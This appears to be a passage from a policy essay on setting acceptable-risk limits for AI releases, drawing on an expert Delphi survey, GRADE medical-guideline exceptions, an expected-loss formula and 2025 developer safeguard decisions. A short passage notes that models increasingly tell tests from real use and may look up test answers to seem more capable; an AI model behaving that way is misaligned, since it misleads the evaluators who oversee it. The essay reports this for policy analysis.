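*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the size of 24 types of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each type, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or an equally grave harm of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

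The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 types of AI risk, assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, the estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five types and above 5 per cent for all 24. For weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21 to 12 per cent.

These figures warrant caution. The organisers could track responses for 826 of the invitations, and only 20 per cent of those people completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more likely to accept. Of the 272 who took part, 79 per cent finished all three rounds. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so as few as 34 people assessed some types of risk. The researchers also warn that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

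Other panels have given much lower figures. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, or about 1.5 per cent over five years if the annual risk stayed constant. The Delphi category also includes cyberattacks and financial losses, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they would lead to very different policies if someone treated them as estimates of the same thing.

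The study describes 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", but also says that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Hardly anyone would disagree if the catastrophe were a million deaths, but the answer is less clear for the financial level of harm. If cybercrime already costs about 500 billion dollars a year, an increase of a fifth because of AI would count as a catastrophe. A government might well accept some chance of that in return for large benefits, but not the same chance of a million deaths. The experts gave one probability for both, so a reader can't tell which harm they had in mind.

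These results can help a government decide which risks to examine first, and they support the view that safeguards are worth having. A developer can't use them to decide whether to release a particular model, because the experts estimated the risk from AI as a whole.

### Who should decide

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They know their models best and can change a threshold within days when a test shows it no longer makes sense. But they profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Of the 98 statements in the Oxford survey, experts disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Google DeepMind has itself written that society should judge how severe a harm is.

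An independent body of experts would have less to gain from a release and understand the estimates. It could check whether a limit made technical sense, but its members would still apply their own values. The Delphi study similarly treats disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as mostly empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. Further data would not settle disagreement about who is responsible for the risks, which the study treats as mostly a matter of values.

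Governments can claim a mandate from voters, and regulators can enforce the same limit on every company, which would remove the pressure to match whichever company has the weakest limit. But they depend on developers for information, tend to act slowly, and have no authority over a model released abroad. The experts surveyed tended to oppose letting governments set thresholds alone (−0.42).

The public has the strongest claim to a say because it bears the risk. Some participants in the survey doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That is a fair objection to asking the public how likely an attack is, but a weaker objection to asking what likelihood it would accept. Once an interviewer had taken them through the choices, the patients in the warfarin study could say how many bleeds they would tolerate. But they were weighing familiar harms to themselves, and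 most people would find it harder to judge a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for a government to set the limit after consulting the public, experts to estimate the risk, and developers to work out the matching capability thresholds for outsiders to check. The survey only partly supports this. Its experts were neutral (−0.03) on governments setting outer bounds and companies setting their own thresholds within them. They preferred panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Such a panel would still need a rule for handling disagreement among its members.

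Until someone else sets a limit, a developer can at least follow the guideline panels' example and publish the values behind the limit it sets for itself. In the invented case, it could write: "We assume that the public would accept an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills more than 50 people, in return for the model's benefits to medical research." A reader who disagrees could then challenge that assumption without knowing anything about laboratory work.

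## Deciding on low-certainty evidence and for how long

A developer can set a limit on risk without knowing whether its model exceeds that limit. In the running example, the evidence about the model's uplift has very low certainty, and the developer can't decide whether to release the model from that rating alone. Guideline panels often have to advise doctors based on evidence this weak. GRADE has a default rule for such cases, with five exceptions.

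### GRADE's default

In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. When it is low, recommendations should be conditional "under all but special circumstances". Panels advising individual patients mainly consider the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when a panel advises a whole population.

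*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains the default by noting that a panel that is unsure how much good and harm a treatment does can hardly be sure that the good outweighs the harm. A strong recommendation means that almost all well-informed patients would choose the treatment, while a conditional one means that most would but some would not, so doctors need to ask the patient.

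An AI developer can't consult everyone its model might harm. Its closest equivalent to medicine's conditional recommendation is a decision it can limit and reverse, such as releasing the model to a few customers, with safeguards, for a fixed period. This protects people less than the medical approach does, because the developer still makes the choice instead of the people at risk.

### The five exceptions

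MAGICapp is software that panels use to write guidelines. Its help page *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes five situations in which a strong recommendation may be justified despite low-certainty evidence. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, a list extracted from a 2013 paper by Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, gives the original wording and some different examples.

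1. The patient may die, and the treatment might help. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza, although the evidence came from seasonal influenza, because the disease kills many patients and there was no effective alternative. The 2013 example is giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull.
2. The benefit is uncertain and the harm is certain. An international panel recommended against treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, with azathioprine and steroids. Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer are another example.
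3. Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful or cheaper. For an early lymphoma of the stomach, weak evidence suggests that clearing the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* works as well as radiotherapy or removing the stomach, and good evidence shows that it does less harm.
4. Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be more harmful. Several anticoagulants work about equally well in pregnancy, but weak evidence suggests that some of the newer ones could harm the unborn child, so a panel recommended against those.
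5. The treatment may cause catastrophic harm. Testosterone improves bone density and muscle strength in men who lack it. Weak evidence suggests that it helps prostate cancer to spread, so the Endocrine Society recommended against it for men with that cancer.

The two sources differ on the last exception. In the 2013 wording, the panel needs high-quality evidence that the benefits are modest. In MAGICapp's version, both the size and the certainty of the benefit can vary. A developer whose model might bring large benefits could therefore use the exception under the newer wording but not the older one.

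### How often panels depart from the default

Panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence, even though these are meant to be exceptions. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined the eight Irish national guidelines that used GRADE. Of the 151 strong recommendations in these guidelines, 96 (64 per cent) were discordant, with 60 based on very low certainty evidence, 18 on low certainty evidence and 18 on no studies.

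Chong and colleagues then checked which of the 78 discordant recommendations with some evidence fit GRADE's exceptions. The count is 55 in their text and 57 in their table, which breaks down as follows.

| Exception | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | 36 |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | 14 |
| Apparently equal benefit, one option clearly less harmful or cheaper | 6 |
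| Equal benefit, one option possibly more harmful | 1 |
| Possible catastrophic harm | 0 |

Most of the recommendations that did not match any exception dealt with local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. The researchers had to infer the panels' reasons because none of the eight guidelines mentioned an exception. Half of the guidelines were about emergencies, which helps explain both the high share of discordant recommendations and the number of life-threatening situations. Elsewhere, the share of strong recommendations that are discordant is 12 per cent in UpToDate (an electronic textbook), 47 per cent in American infectious disease guidelines, and over half in World Health Organization guidelines from 2007 to 2012.

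Some panels have poor reasons for departing from the default. Chong and colleagues cite earlier research in which panel members worried that people would ignore a conditional recommendation, or wanted to meet the needs of health ministries. Using consensus methods seems to make the problem worse. According to an NHS summary of Yao and colleagues' study, when panels used these methods, the odds of an inappropriate discordant recommendation were 2.6 times as high in American cardiology guidelines and 5.1 times as high in oncology guidelines.

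Public health panels have also used reasons outside the five exceptions. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* records one such reason, which is long experience of an intervention with no known harm, as with folic acid supplements that people planning a pregnancy take without supervision. An AI developer could make the same argument about an earlier model that millions of people have used, but the argument would be weak for a rare catastrophe, because a year without an attack would be almost certain even if the risk were ten times the invented figure of 1 in 5,000.

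### The exceptions applied to AI

Each of GRADE's exceptions has a rough counterpart among the decisions that AI developers make.

| Exception | A comparable decision about AI |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening situation | Add a safeguard that might prevent a deadly attack, though nobody has shown that it would |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Reject a filter that might stop a few attackers but certainly blocks thousands of researchers |
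| Apparently equal benefit, one option clearly less harmful or cheaper | Choose whichever of two similar filters blocks fewer harmless requests |
| Equal benefit, one option possibly more harmful | Run the model on the company's own servers instead of letting people download it, if customers would be equally well served |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Don't offer detailed laboratory help to everyone if weak evidence suggests that it would help attackers |

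These don't all favour caution. A developer could use the second to argue against a safeguard, although it would need good evidence of how many researchers the safeguard blocks. It could also turn the first around and argue for immediate release because the model might save lives. That comparison is weak for a general release because the patient with avian influenza has no good alternative and bears the drug's risk himself, whereas a released model puts other people at risk. It would be a much better argument for giving early access to a team working on an outbreak.

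Under the last two GRADE exceptions, low-certainty evidence of harm can justify a strong recommendation against an option, but no exception lets a panel strongly recommend an option merely because low-certainty evidence suggests it is harmless. The closest is the life-threatening exception, which allows weak evidence about side effects, but only because the patient may die without the treatment.

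Anyone borrowing this approach would have no worked cases to copy from the Irish guidelines, because Chong and colleagues found no use there of the exception that matters most for AI. The approach also requires some evidence, even if it is weak. The panel on testosterone had some indication that the drug spreads cancer. In the invented example, the expert who watched two beginners succeed with the model has offered something comparable, but an expert who answered 25 and left the rest of the form blank would not have.

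### The argument for the asymmetry

The general argument for acting on weaker evidence of danger than of safety has four premises.

1. If a dangerous model goes out without safeguards, the harm may be very large and nobody can undo it.
2. If a harmless model goes out with safeguards it didn't need, the cost is smaller and the developer can remove them later.
3. The evidence is too weak to show which kind of model the developer has.
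4. When the evidence leaves both possibilities open, the developer should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

It follows that the developer should add safeguards even if the model is more likely to be harmless than dangerous, as long as the danger is likely enough. How likely depends on the costs. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of the safeguard, and *L* the expected harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous, the developer should add it when

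*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose that, if the danger is real, the safeguard would prevent harm five times as great as the burden of adding it (an invented ratio). The developer should add it whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20 per cent. The next table shows the effect of a panel judgment with a likelihood ratio of 2, towards either danger or safety.

| Chance of danger before | After a judgment of "dangerous" | After a judgment of "safe" |
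|---|---|---|
| 15% | 26%: add the safeguard | 8%: leave it out |
| 30% | 46%: add it | 18%: leave it out |
| 50% | 67%: add it | 33%: add it anyway |

The two judgments are equally strong evidence, since each changes the odds by a factor of 2. Their effect on the decision depends on where the reviewer starts relative to the 20 per cent line. A reviewer who has no idea either way should want the safeguard even before hearing from the panel, and would need evidence of safety that changes the odds by a factor of at least 4 to drop it. A weak judgment of safety still has some value, and it can be enough for a reviewer who is already close to the line.

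Failing a test is also weaker evidence than passing one, because a pass usually shows that the model can do the task, while careless prompting can make a capable model fail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model might do with better prompting or further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

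High scores can also mislead. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may look up test answers and appear to reason better than it does. Most of the forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial also expected the models to help novices more than the trial measured, so reviewers can't assume that experts who say "dangerous" are more reliable than experts who say "safe".

### Two decisions made without proof

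In 2025 two developers acted on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections, the ASL-3 Standard, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's policy at the time required these protections unless a model was clearly below the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

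The new measures were fairly narrow. Separate classifiers monitored users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some mistaken refusals of legitimate questions. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. If Anthropic later concluded that the model was below the threshold, it might "remove or adjust" the protections.

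OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer. A model met the company's threshold for "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is close to the invented leaf claim. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent had reached this threshold but treated the model as if it had. Fortune (2025) quoted a staff member who believed releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for experts to review.

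Both decisions fit the asymmetry argument well, because the measures were targeted and reversible. Neither company held its product back. The Active Site trial later found no significant uplift from that year's leading models, but its results were too imprecise to show that the safeguards had been unnecessary. If the safeguards were unnecessary, the companies mostly lost some computing power and annoyed some scientists, which is the kind of low regret that GRADE's exceptions rely on.

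In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold. Unlike the 2025 decisions, this one spared the company from writing an affirmative case about misaligned goals. By the asymmetry argument, it therefore needed more support than either of the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so Anthropic did not have to convince anyone outside the company that the decision had this support.

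### Objections to acting early

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" facing governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy. Developers face the same dilemma, which exists only because acting early also has drawbacks that the asymmetry argument can understate.

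One such downside is losing the good that the model would have done. OpenAI expects its models to speed up drug discovery, improve vaccines and uncover treatments for rare diseases. If a safeguard delays a vaccine, people may die, and removing the safeguard later won't bring them back. That contradicts the premise that unnecessary caution does little harm and can be reversed. Such losses raise *C* in the formula. If *C* rose to four-fifths of *L*, the developer should add the safeguard only if the chance of danger exceeded 80 per cent, and the asymmetry would favour release. *L* falls if attackers can use another company's model instead, which also raises this threshold.

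This objection is much stronger against delaying a model than against restricting a small part of it. A six-month delay affects every user, most of whom never ask about biology, while a filter on detailed laboratory help affects only a few, and the developer can exempt verified institutions. The 2025 decisions are therefore good precedents for narrow safeguards but are little help in deciding whether to postpone a release.

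Another objection is that experts may overstate the danger. If a weak judgment of danger is enough to trigger safeguards, a rival's adviser or a determined campaigner can do so just by sounding alarmed. Even an expert with no such interest may expect more blame for missing a catastrophe than for wrongly predicting one. Developers can limit this bias by acting only on judgments that come with a stated basis and by publishing the experts' interests. Experts paid by the developer face the opposite pressure, to understate danger, but this won't reliably cancel out the bias.

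The hardest objection to answer is that caution may have no stopping point. Each new model might be dangerous, and no study can prove that its uplift is zero. In principle the formula supplies a stopping point, because the developer can drop the safeguard once *p* falls below *C*/*L*. But *L* is a guess, and someone worried enough can always make it larger. If the safeguard would prevent harm 1,000 times as large as its cost, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. A reviewer starting from even odds would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to drop the safeguard, and no affordable trial would provide that. Withholding a model could also lead to catastrophe, since the model might have helped to stop a pandemic.

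A developer can commit to revisiting this question by a set date and to acting on the result of a chosen study, but it can't settle the question by thinking harder about *L*.

### How long a judgment may stand

Medical guidelines go out of date too. According to *Updating* (2024), guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), developers might review a traditional guideline every five years but a living guideline within the year. Developers of a living guideline keep searching for new evidence and can link a recommendation to the trials in progress that might change it. An AI developer could do the same by naming the relevant study beside each judgment in its safety case.

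Frequent updating is hard to keep up. During the covid-19 pandemic, an Australian taskforce revised its guidelines every week, a pace that Health Voices called neither sustainable nor necessary in the long term. Ordinary review dates often pass without a review. *Time for an Update* found that most high-priority conditions in Australia had no up-to-date, evidence-based guideline. Of 18 guidelines the NHMRC had approved, only five were still approved and less than five years old.

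A review date therefore needs a consequence. If a judgment of safety expires, the claim it supported should count as unsupported, and any safeguards removed because of it should be restored. If a judgment of danger expires, the safeguard should stay, since dropping it for that reason alone would be reckless, but the developer should have to publish a new decision with new reasons. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic named the conclusion that would allow it to relax its protections, but gave no date for reaching that conclusion and named no study that would settle the question.

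A review date alone is not enough, because a model can change the week after a review. The developer also needs triggers, which are events that reopen the decision early. These work best if the developer chooses them before it knows the results, for the same reason that it should fix its pooling method in advance. Many developers already make if-then commitments about capabilities, promising certain safeguards if a model becomes able to do certain things. Triggers for a judgment would be similar, but would also specify what evidence allows the developer to relax its safeguards.

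### Trials and release schedules

A randomised trial is usually the best replacement for expert judgment about uplift. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, explains in his reflections for METR why developers can't simply run such a trial before each release. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, but a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Until recently this didn't matter much, because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and companies could use those scores to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer use the scores this way.

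Righetti proposes running trials alongside the release schedule, perhaps every six months, each covering several models. Companies would keep testing every new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. If constant evidence were needed for a period, researchers could run a trial continuously, recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

His proposal works only if companies can reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has let people download its model can't do this. The proposal also fails if the trials are too far apart or the possible harm between them is intolerable. So the same weak judgment may be good enough for a hosted model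 but not for a downloadable one.

Skilled people are harder to find for these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, compared with an estimated 0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and 2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is easy once researchers have recruited the participants. But the trial occupied a team of four full-time for more than a year, and Righetti expects trials of other threats, such as AI helping teams of experts to design new weapons, to be considerably harder.

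He also warns against treating a trial as conclusive. Other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial could understate what people will eventually do with it. He recommends looking at all the available evidence and registering predictions in advance.

Righetti separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. Good classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result before starting will be too late or will have to delay its product. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block, which would lower *C* and partly answer the objection about lost benefits. He urges companies to think beforehand about which results would make safeguards necessary.

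### A decision on the invented model

The invented developer now has to decide whether to use the safeguard. After considering the panel and the two beginners, a reviewer who began at even odds was 40 per cent confident that the uplift was below 5 percentage points, so the chance that the leaf claim is false is 60 per cent. For a reviewer who began at 80 per cent confidence and ended at 73 per cent, it is 27 per cent. If the claim is false and the safeguard would then prevent five times as much harm as it costs, the safeguard is worth using when that chance is above 20 per cent, as it is for both reviewers. Only a reviewer who began at least 86 per cent confident would decide against it.

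The developer therefore releases the model but offers detailed laboratory help only to verified institutions. In GRADE's terms, this is a strong recommendation against unrestricted release on very low certainty evidence. Unlike the Irish panels, the developer names the exception it relies on, which is possible catastrophic harm. It gives up only a modest benefit, because most people who legitimately need such help work at an institution that can pass the checks. It also replaces the leaf claim about novices in its safety case with a claim about the identity checks.

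The decision record might contain these entries, all of them invented.

| Entry | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release on 1 March, with detailed laboratory help for verified institutions only |
| Expires | 1 September, or when a successor model replaces this one |
| Trigger for an earlier review | An update raises the benchmark score from 48 to 65 per cent, the average for working scientists |
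| Trigger for suspending laboratory help altogether | More than 2 of 50 hired testers get past the identity checks |
| Study that would replace the judgment | A randomised trial of the release model with 1,100 attempts in each group |
| Result that would lift the restriction | A 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift that lies wholly below 5 points |

If 20 per cent of novices succeed without the model, a trial of that size would have to find an uplift of about 1.6 percentage points or less to meet the last condition. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 8, a favourable trial would raise the first reviewer's confidence from 40 to 84 per cent, leaving a 16 per cent chance of danger, which is below the line.

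A smaller trial would be cheaper but could not justify lifting the restriction. With 150 people in each group, the interval would reach about 9 points even if the measured uplift were zero. The trial might support a weaker claim, such as an uplift below 15 points, but the developer would then have to show that the rest of its safety case still holds with that much uplift.

The full trial is unlikely to produce results by 1 September, given how long the Active Site team needed. The developer will then have to decide again without them, and asking the same ten experts the same question would add almost nothing. The developer therefore commits to renewing the restriction only if it has at least one new set of observations, such as a dozen novices attempting the stand-in tasks, and a published date for the trial's results. If it can't produce either, the restriction stays in place for three more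 months while an outside reviewer decides whether to extend it.
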